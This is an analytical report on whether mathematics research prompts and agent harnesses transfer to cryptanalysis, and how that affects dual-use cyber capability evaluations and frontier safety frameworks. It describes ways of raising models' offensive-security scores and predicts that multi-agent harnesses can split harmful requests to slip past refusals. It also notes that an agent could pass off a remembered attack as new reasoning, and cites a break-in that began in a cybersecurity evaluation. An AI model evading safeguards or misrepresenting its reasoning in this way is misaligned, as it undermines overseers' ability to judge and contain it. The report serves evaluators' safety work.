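An agent must submit a program that wins a formal game, for example by recovering a secret key. The software then runs the program against fresh secrets. In games where a guess would be right half the time, the program must win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which guessing would do about once in 800 tries. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved in at least one of two runs.

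| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2, easiest version | Tier 2, hardest weakened version | Tier 2, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 65.3 | 14.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5 | 22.1 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5 | 17.1 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5 | 19.3 | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7 | 35.7 | 16.9 | 8.9 |

GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 are missing because their safeguards blocked the tests. The last column makes the models look better at cryptanalysis than they were. Together they broke 14 schemes at full strength, but ten of those breaks exploited bugs in the code that came with the scheme, and two exploited gaps in the specification. Only the breaks of SpoC and KINDI exploited flaws in the design.

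Fluri and colleagues don't report mathematics scores for these models, and adding them would give little evidence of transfer from mathematics to cryptanalysis. With five models, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Even a perfect correlation could mean only that newer and larger models are better at everything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke nine of the Tier 1 schemes and Sonnet 5 broke 37, but Sonnet 5 is probably better in many other fields too.

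*AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides cryptography more usefully, with 135 multiple-choice questions, 150 challenges in which a model must exploit a planted weakness, and 30 proof problems. Comparing results on the last two could show whether models that are good at proofs are also good at attacks, at least within cryptography. To learn whether training in mathematics makes a model better at attacks, researchers would have to train two copies of the same model, only one of them on extra mathematics.

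In most failed Tier 1 tasks, the model had found the right weakness and often named the right attack, but ran out of time while turning it into a working program. To check this, Fluri and colleagues put the paper describing the published attack in the agent's folder. Successes rose from 36 to 45 for Opus 4.8, from 37 to 40 for Sonnet 5 and from 42 to 44 for Mythos 5. Opus gained most because it had been choosing harder games than it needed to, and the paper showed the easier one. In nearly half of the tasks it solved, the agent never opened the paper.

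So work on known attacks mostly lacks engineering and good judgement about targets. A prompt from mathematics, where the product is an argument, would probably help little with either.

Mathematical invention matters more in attacking AIMer, a signature scheme that a new algebraic method broke in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. The researchers gave six models decreasing amounts of data. With enough data, some recovered the secret using simpler algebra of their own, but none rebuilt the published method, and all failed with the two smallest amounts. Luck clearly played a part, since two models succeeded with unlimited data and failed with less, while another two did the opposite.

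KINDI comes closest to a direct link between the fields. Its designers left out a standard safeguard because they had a proof that the scheme didn't need it. Mythos 5's attack on the scheme exposed a false step in that proof. The adversarial agents in OpenAI's graph theory prompt look for such mistakes, and that instruction could have been useful here almost unchanged. There is no sign that the model needed it, since the benchmark's instructions ask only for working attacks.

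### How much the harness matters

All the models in *CryptanalysisBench* ran in the same general-purpose scaffold, so the scores don't measure how much a better one would help. Two kinds of failure hint that it would help a lot. According to the agents' instructions, the most common reason for a failed run is a frozen terminal, which has nothing to do with mathematics or ciphers. Sonnet 5 often had a correct analysis but didn't finish the two files it had to submit.

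The benchmark also accepts only attacks that run, so an agent that rediscovered the seven-round AES result from Anthropic's harness would get no credit. If a model does worse on the benchmark than in Anthropic's searches, the cause could therefore be the scaffold, the two-hour limit or the scoring rule. An informative comparison would run Mythos 5 in both the standard scaffold and the multi-agent HAWK harness, with the same number of tokens and the same runnable tasks.

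The prompts also tell agents to work from first principles rather than recall solutions from training. On one task, Mythos 5 noted that known attacks existed and then reminded itself to follow that rule. An agent could respond to this instruction by presenting a remembered attack as a new derivation, which would make its reasoning look more general than it is.

### The lattice papers of November

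On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, which underlies the main US standards for resisting quantum computers. An internal research version of Claude found the results. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one paper describes a new quantum attack and the other three support the security of lattice systems.

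The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of independent cryptographers that includes Green, assessed the attack in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It judged that the computation required grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than researchers had expected, but that at the sizes in use the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are themselves far from feasible. The group expects improvements to the attack and advises continuing the move to the new standards.

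The papers are in a public repository called "formal-math", but a shared repository is weak evidence that their prompts came from Anthropic's mathematical work. Exame's *Claude descobre como atacar (em teoria) a criptografia do futuro* (2026) reports that the repository credits the internal model with the discoveries and AI models with the formal proofs, but the article gives no prompt and describes no harness. The lattice results therefore add to the evidence that Claude is capable in both fields, but do not yet show that a prompt transferred between them.

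The harnesses are more clearly similar. The HAWK agents worked in a harness similar to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the Riemann attempt used Claude Code itself. Anthropic also used a multi-agent harness based on Claude Code to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took a little under two weeks and used about six billion tokens. None of these runs had a control with a different harness.

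The verifier is the clearest transfer from mathematics. The lattice papers came with Lean proofs, as the Riemann result had in August, whereas two people had spent nearly a month reading the AES attack. Lean suits the new attack better than a test run would, because the claim is about how the required computation grows and no computer could carry out the attack. Experts are still needed because, according to Exame, the documentation lists differences between the formal statements and the papers and states that reviewers have to judge whether the two match.

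Anthropic also told CIRG that it had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Chris Peikert, a member of the panel, had urged AI laboratories a few days earlier to publish their failed attempts, because these help researchers judge which schemes to trust. The first runs on AES had also found nothing, so how reassuring a failed search is depends on the prompts and on how long the model searched.

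## What transfer means for testing dual-use capabilities

Safety evaluators test models for dual-use capabilities, which can serve both defence and attack, such as finding software flaws. If a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may not have found the prompt and harness that bring it out. A research prompt borrowed from mathematics could therefore reveal an ability that earlier tests missed and change the decision on whether the model is safe to release.

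### How an evaluation reaches a verdict

Companies that build the most capable models publish frameworks for these decisions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, describes their common structure. A company identifies severe risks, sets capability thresholds, tests its models against them and adds safeguards when a model reaches one. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) breaks the reasoning about cyberattacks into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. With the threshold added, the steps are roughly these:

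1. Describe how someone could use the model to cause serious harm.
2. Choose tasks that stand in for that harm, such as finding planted flaws.
3. Fix the settings, including the prompt, the harness, the budget and the number of attempts.
4. Run the tasks and score them.
5. Compare the score with a threshold, leaving a safety margin for whatever the test may have missed.

The thresholds in the frameworks are mostly descriptions of what a model can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has High capability in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model can reach the next level, Critical, by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI also sets "indicative thresholds", which are test scores chosen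 in advance as signs that a model may have reached a level. A group of company leaders then reviews the results and can ask for more evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model.

Evaluators can base a verdict on what they cannot rule out. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra may meet the threshold, but neither announcement concluded that it did.

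Even an accurate score measures only part of the risk. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that evaluators also need to consider whether attackers would adopt a model and how much damage they could do with it. In its case study, models readily helped with realistic security tasks and were moderately accurate, but the paper rated the risk as only moderate because the help gave attackers little operational advantage. Better prompts would raise the accuracy but might not change that advantage.

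### One model, two verdicts

In the earlier example of 100 programs with planted flaws, the choice of prompt can decide whether evaluators treat a model as dangerous. Suppose they do so if it can solve 35 of the programs. The scores are the same invented ones, and the intervals assume one run per program.

| Prompt | Programs solved | 95% interval | Verdict at a threshold of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
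| Plain | 20 | 13 to 29 | Below |
| Generic | 28 | 20 to 37 | Below |
| Borrowed from Lean | 32 | 24 to 42 | Below |
| Developed for auditing | 40 | 31 to 50 | Above |

The model is the same in every row. Evaluators who used only the plain prompt, or only the borrowed one, would judge it safe. Someone with the auditing prompt could then use the capability that the threshold was meant to detect.

The plain prompt gives the most misleading result because its whole interval is below 35, which makes the wrong verdict look secure. The interval reflects only chance variation in the choice of programs and the course of each run, not how much a better prompt could raise the score. Testing on more programs would therefore make the evaluators more confident in the wrong answer. The borrowed prompt's interval at least includes 35, which should stop a careful evaluator from clearing the model.

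This is why evaluators call a score from weak elicitation a lower bound. Let E be the set of prompts and harnesses they try, A the set an attacker could put together, and s(h) the model's true success rate with set-up h. If A includes everything in E, then:

- highest s(h) in E ≤ highest s(h) in A

Trying another set-up can raise the left side but never lower it. This rule applies to true success rates. A measured score can still be too high because answers leaked, the verifier accepted wrong answers, or the best of many prompts scored well by chance, so the earlier precautions about held-out tasks still apply. An outsider may also do worse than the evaluators if the released model refuses harmful requests, but that difference comes from the safeguards, which companies assess separately.

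A safety margin allows for the gap between the two sides. If earlier models gained about 20 points from a good auditing prompt, evaluators using only the plain prompt should flag a model once it solves 35 − 20 = 15 programs. The borrowed prompt leaves a gap of 8 points, so evaluators using it could set the threshold at 27. Both rules catch the model in the table, but the first would also flag a weak model that solves 16 programs with the plain prompt, even though it solves only 21 with the best one. Better elicitation therefore reduces false alarms as well as missed dangers. However, the gap on a new model may differ from the gap on earlier ones, and evaluators can't measure it until someone has written the better prompt.

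### How much elicitation can raise a security score

Real gaps can be about as large as the invented one. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested how far an attacker with a small budget could improve an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model. They used capture-the-flag tasks from a high-school competition, in which the agent must recover a hidden piece of text called a flag. They used 54 tasks for development and 36 for the test. The agent got no help from experts or stronger models.

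| Method | What changes | Must the attacker be able to start afresh? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Nothing except the number of tries | Yes | Clear gains that shrink with each try |
| Longer runs | The limit on steps, from 10 up to 30 | No | Clear gains, limited by agents repeating the same command |
| Prompt refinement | The model rewrites the task prompt after each failure | Yes | The largest gain |
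| Self-training | The model trains on 33 of its own successful runs | No | Gains on new tasks, but less varied attempts after longer training |
| Workflow refinement | The model redesigns its own harness using the development tasks | No | Better designs, with a lot of noise along the way |

The unimproved agent solved an average of 58% of the test tasks in a single attempt. With eight hours on one high-end processor, costing less than $36, the best method raised this to above 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%. This is about eight more tasks out of 36.

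Part of this gain comes from comparing one attempt with several. If an agent solves a task in c of k₀ runs, the chance that at least one of k runs drawn from them succeeds is:

- pass@k = 1 − C(k₀ − c, k) / C(k₀, k)

If an agent solves a task in 3 of 12 runs, its pass@1 is 25%, but its pass@4 (the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds) is about 75%. Allowing more attempts raises the score without making the agent any better at the task. But retries don't explain all of the improvement, because refining the prompt worked better than repeated attempts with the original one, and each refinement took only one extra model call.

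Retries are a realistic advantage for some attackers. Someone studying a copy of a program on their own computer can start again as often as they like and will know when an attack works, but a live login page may lock the account after a few failures. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend assessing the two situations separately. They also recommend raising the number of attempts and steps until the score stops improving, and showing that it has.

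Most earlier tests had explored less. According to Wei and colleagues, the UK and US government AI safety institutes gave OpenAI's o1 ten attempts per task and tried step limits of up to 100. OpenAI gave o3 and o4-mini 12 attempts, and Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 30. None of these tests included refining the prompt or the workflow.

The experiment used a small model and easy tasks, and models have improved much since. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's own capture-the-flag test in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. This 49-point rise is about twice the gain from the $36 of elicitation. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but a new model can clearly raise scores more than a new prompt does.

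The five methods are general and don't rely on knowledge of security. Wei and colleagues adapted one of them, workflow refinement, from Meta Agent Search, which Hu and colleagues had tried on mathematics and reading comprehension. So there is direct evidence that a general way of improving agents works in security. But Wei and colleagues didn't test a finished prompt from another field, and each refined prompt was specific to a single task.

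### The argument for testing general harnesses

Suppose evaluators already have a harness built for security. There is still a case for testing the best general research harness alongside it:

1. A dual-use test should estimate what a plausible attacker could get out of the model.
2. Strong prompts and harnesses for harmless research are public.
3. Some of their benefit transfers to security tasks.
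4. They succeed on some tasks where the evaluators' security harness fails.
5. The test should therefore include the best general harness as well.

Companies already accept the first premise in their frameworks. The second is easy to confirm, since OpenAI published its graph theory prompt and researchers in several fields soon adapted it. Evidence for the third is mixed, because some borrowed prompts and agent designs improved results on new tasks and others worsened them.

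The conclusion depends on the fourth premise, which is easy to overlook. In the example, evaluators who have the auditing prompt get the right verdict without trying the Lean prompt. The Lean prompt adds something only if it solves programs that the auditing prompt doesn't. If the two prompts have 26 solved programs in common, an attacker who tries both will solve 32 + 40 − 26 = 46. But a second attempt with the auditing prompt might have added just as many, so the right comparison is between using both prompts and using the auditing prompt twice.

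The argument is therefore strongest where the specialised harness is weak or doesn't exist. Evaluators working on a new kind of threat may have had only weeks to build one, while mathematicians and programmers have refined theirs for much longer. In an established field with good public playbooks, a general harness is more of a cross-check on the specialised one.

Transfer is probably too small to matter in most cases. But evaluators want the model's best performance, so trying a borrowed harness that does badly only uses computing time and doesn't change the verdict. The First Proof test showed that this computing time can be considerable. Evaluators can reduce it by running the general harness only on tasks that the security harness failed.

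For example, suppose a weaker model solves 25 programs with the auditing prompt, and evaluators try the general harness on a random 30 of the other 75. If the model solves none of the 30, its success rate on such programs is below about 10% with 95% confidence, by the standard rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of trials. Running the harness on all 75 would then add fewer than eight programs, keeping the total under 35. If the model solves several, the evaluators need to do the full run.

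**Verifiers and expertise may be the real bottleneck.** A persistent search strategy is not much use if nobody can tell whether an attempt worked, so the argument applies only to certain fields. Wei and colleagues point out that success is usually obvious in security, because the attacker gains access or reads something secret. In biology, a convincing test may require laboratory work, so many parallel attempts would mostly produce unchecked plans.

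Missing expertise is a more serious problem within security. A general harness doesn't supply the knowledge of flaws that filled most of EVOHUNT's playbooks, or the engineering that agents in *CryptanalysisBench* often lacked. However, an attacker can add security notes to a general workflow, and a test without such notes will underestimate what the two can do together. Evaluators should test the general harness both as published and with their existing domain knowledge added.

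**Stronger models may not need a special prompt.** Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 was much better at adapting its approach instead of persisting with one that had failed. Advice to change course would add little for such a model. If several good harnesses give the same score as the plain prompt, that suggests the lower bound is close to the true limit. Evaluators can't assume the two are close in advance, since the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview still needed pushing before it looked seriously for an attack on AES.

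A harness can also affect whether safeguards work. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) predicts that when a harness splits a request into pieces, the harmful intent will be split up too, and only some of the pieces will trigger a refusal. The paper calls testing this for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats its highest-priority extension. This is still only a prediction, but it gives evaluators a reason to test multi-agent harnesses on the released model as well as on a version without refusals.

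Someone can always invent another harness, so the search for better elicitation needs a limit. The natural limit is the budget and skill of the attacker in the risk model. A test for a well-funded criminal group should probably include a $100,000 search, but a test for a lone amateur needn't.

### What companies and regulators require

Five documents set out most of the current rules. OpenAI published two of them, the *Preparedness Framework* and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and wrote the second to comply with laws in California and the European Union. Two more are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models. The fifth is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) (GPAI is general-purpose AI).

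| Document | Effort required in elicitation | Allowance for what tests miss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Best available harnesses, highest settings, a model version that hardly ever refuses | Any single result counts as a lower bound |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | State-of-the-art evaluations | Safety margins; OpenAI has treated thresholds as crossed when it could not rule them out |
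| Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* | Harnesses, computing time and other aids suited to the threat | Alert thresholds meant to give warning before the next full assessment |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | No specific rule | A reasoned case in regular risk reports |
| European Commission's code | State-of-the-art methods, matched to likely attackers | Less advanced methods only if they can conclusively rule out the risk |

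None of these provisions mentions harnesses from other fields. OpenAI's promise to use the "best presently-available scaffolds" would cover them on a plain reading, but a team that searches only the security literature could believe it had kept the promise. OpenAI also tailors its tests to the access an attacker would have. For example, if it plans to release a model's weights, it should test what capabilities further training can bring out.

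Google acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into elicitation than its own evaluators do, and concludes that evaluations have to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, reasoning that nobody is likely to try harder than Google to speed it up.

Anthropic's policy used to be more exact, and until October 2024 it mentioned spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer before a threshold. Anthropic replaced both with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of adversaries, because specific methods go out of date and the science was not mature enough to predict the right buffer. A later version, apparently from 2025, still required a model's capabilities to be "sufficiently far away" from a threshold before Anthropic could deploy it without stronger safeguards. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current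 version has no specific elicitation rule.

That policy has no threshold for cyberattacks either. Anthropic covers them in a separate compliance framework, under which it says it assesses models using a system of capability tiers.

The European code gives more detail on methods. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an appendix requires evaluators to minimise under-elicitation and any deception by the model. The appendix's examples of how to do this include changing the prompt, harness, tools and computing time, and training the model further. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the code is voluntary. Developers may show compliance with the underlying law in other ways, and the Commission has been able to enforce that law since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's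 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Independent evaluators also influence these rules. OpenAI lists METR's early proposal for responsible scaling policies among several sources for its approach. METR (2025) also hosts a copy of a developer's framework that requires state-of-the-art elicitation and specifies when the developer must run light or full tests during development and deployment.

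### Should a leap in mathematics trigger security tests?

Companies usually run security tests on new frontier models anyway. It is harder to decide whether to test again when a company updates an existing model or when people find new ways to use an unchanged one.

Google's rules come closest to making a gain in mathematics a trigger for further testing. After post-training, Google checks whether a model's abilities have changed materially, partly by looking at general benchmarks. It may then run light versions of its security tests, followed by a full assessment if the change could undermine its earlier conclusion. OpenAI's rules also cover updates that bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A large improvement in mathematics could count under either company's rules, though neither mentions mathematics specifically.

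The evidence that mathematical ability predicts skill at attacks is weak, but a cheap test doesn't need strong evidence. Suppose one update in ten brings a jump in security ability. Suppose also that a leap in mathematics accompanies 80% of those updates and 30% of the others. After a leap in mathematics, the chance of a jump in security is:

- (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.08 / 0.35 ≈ 23%

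These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the right kind of response. A rise from 10% to 23% justifies a few days of testing but not an announcement that the model is dangerous. Without a leap in mathematics, the chance falls to about 3% but not to zero, so the decision to run security tests can't depend on mathematics results alone.

OpenAI's security warning about Astra fits the idea that mathematical and security abilities rise together. A month later, GPT-6 Astra, presumably the same model, produced results in several branches of mathematics. Because the warning came first, a rule requiring security tests only after a model had produced mathematical results would have taken effect too late.

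A leap in capability may also come from a new prompt or harness, with no change to the model. Google's check follows a training run, so it might not catch this. OpenAI says it monitors new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed, so it decides when to reassess them.

Evaluators can find the cause of a leap in capability by testing both the old and new models with both the old and new prompts. If the old model makes the same leap with the new prompt, the gain came from better elicitation, and every deployed model of similar ability needs a new security test, including models that passed months ago. If only the new model makes the leap, assessing that model is enough.

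The retest also has to be able to change the model's rating. OpenAI was already treating the GPT-5.6 family as High in cybersecurity in July 2026, the month of the cycle double cover proof. A retest with the new prompt could have changed that rating only by finding Critical capability, which easy tasks could not have shown. For a model just below High, a few dozen moderately difficult tasks might have been enough to decide the rating.

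### Does publishing a research prompt carry risk?

The risk from publishing a prompt depends on what it adds to the prompts people can already get. In the example, the Lean prompt raises the score from 20 to 32, but anyone can write a generic prompt that reaches 28. Publishing the Lean prompt would raise attackers' scores by about 4 points, not 12. If the auditing prompt is already public, the Lean prompt can help only on programs where the auditing prompt fails.

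Publishing a general research prompt like OpenAI's probably adds little risk, because its main instructions are close to those software auditors had already published. Keeping it secret wouldn't stop a determined attacker either, since Wei and colleagues had a small model improve its own prompts for less than $36.

Keeping a prompt secret also prevents other researchers from reproducing the result and outside evaluators from including the prompt in their tests. Defenders may gain more from a search strategy than attackers do, because they can always run it on a private copy of their own software. Attackers can do the same with open-source code, but may get only one attempt against a live system.

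There is more reason for caution when a prompt or playbook contains detailed security knowledge and works with open-weight models, because users can remove those models' safeguards. EVOHUNT showed that such a playbook can help weaker models, although their success rates stayed low. Cloudflare nevertheless published its audit playbook, which could help many software maintainers who don't have a security team.

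A researcher who is unsure whether to publish a prompt can test it first. The most useful test compares it with the best public prompt, using an open-weight model and tasks with planted flaws. If the two prompts score about the same, there is little reason to withhold the new one. If the model passes a threshold only with the new prompt, the researcher can first give the prompt to evaluators and the maintainers of affected software, then publish the general findings without the procedure.

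### A checklist for an evaluator

1. Describe the attacker before choosing the tests. Include their money, skill and time, whether they have the model's weights, and whether they can retry without being noticed.
2. Fix the threshold, the scoring rule and the safety margin in advance. Decide what result would mean "cannot rule out", and who acts on it.
3. Test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. Test the released version too if the verdict relies on its safeguards.
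4. Compare at least four set-ups: a plain prompt, a generic one, the best security harness and the best general research harness. Add the security team's notes to the general harness in a further run.
5. Choose the best version of each set-up on practice tasks, and score it on tasks that nobody used for tuning.
6. Increase the attempts, steps and computing time until the score levels off or reaches the attacker's budget. Publish the curve so that readers can see which happened.
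7. Report separate scores for targets that an attacker can copy and reset, and for live ones.
8. If a full run of the general harness is too expensive, try it on a random sample of the tasks that the security harness failed.
9. Read the records of failed runs. A frozen terminal, an early surrender and a real lack of ability all produce the same zero.
10. Seal off the test environment, and make the containment stronger as the harness improves. OpenAI cited the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in one of its own cybersecurity evaluations, as a sign of the growing risks from capable systems.
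11. Put a date on the verdict and list what would reopen it, such as a model update, a new tool, a better public harness or an unexpected leap in another field.
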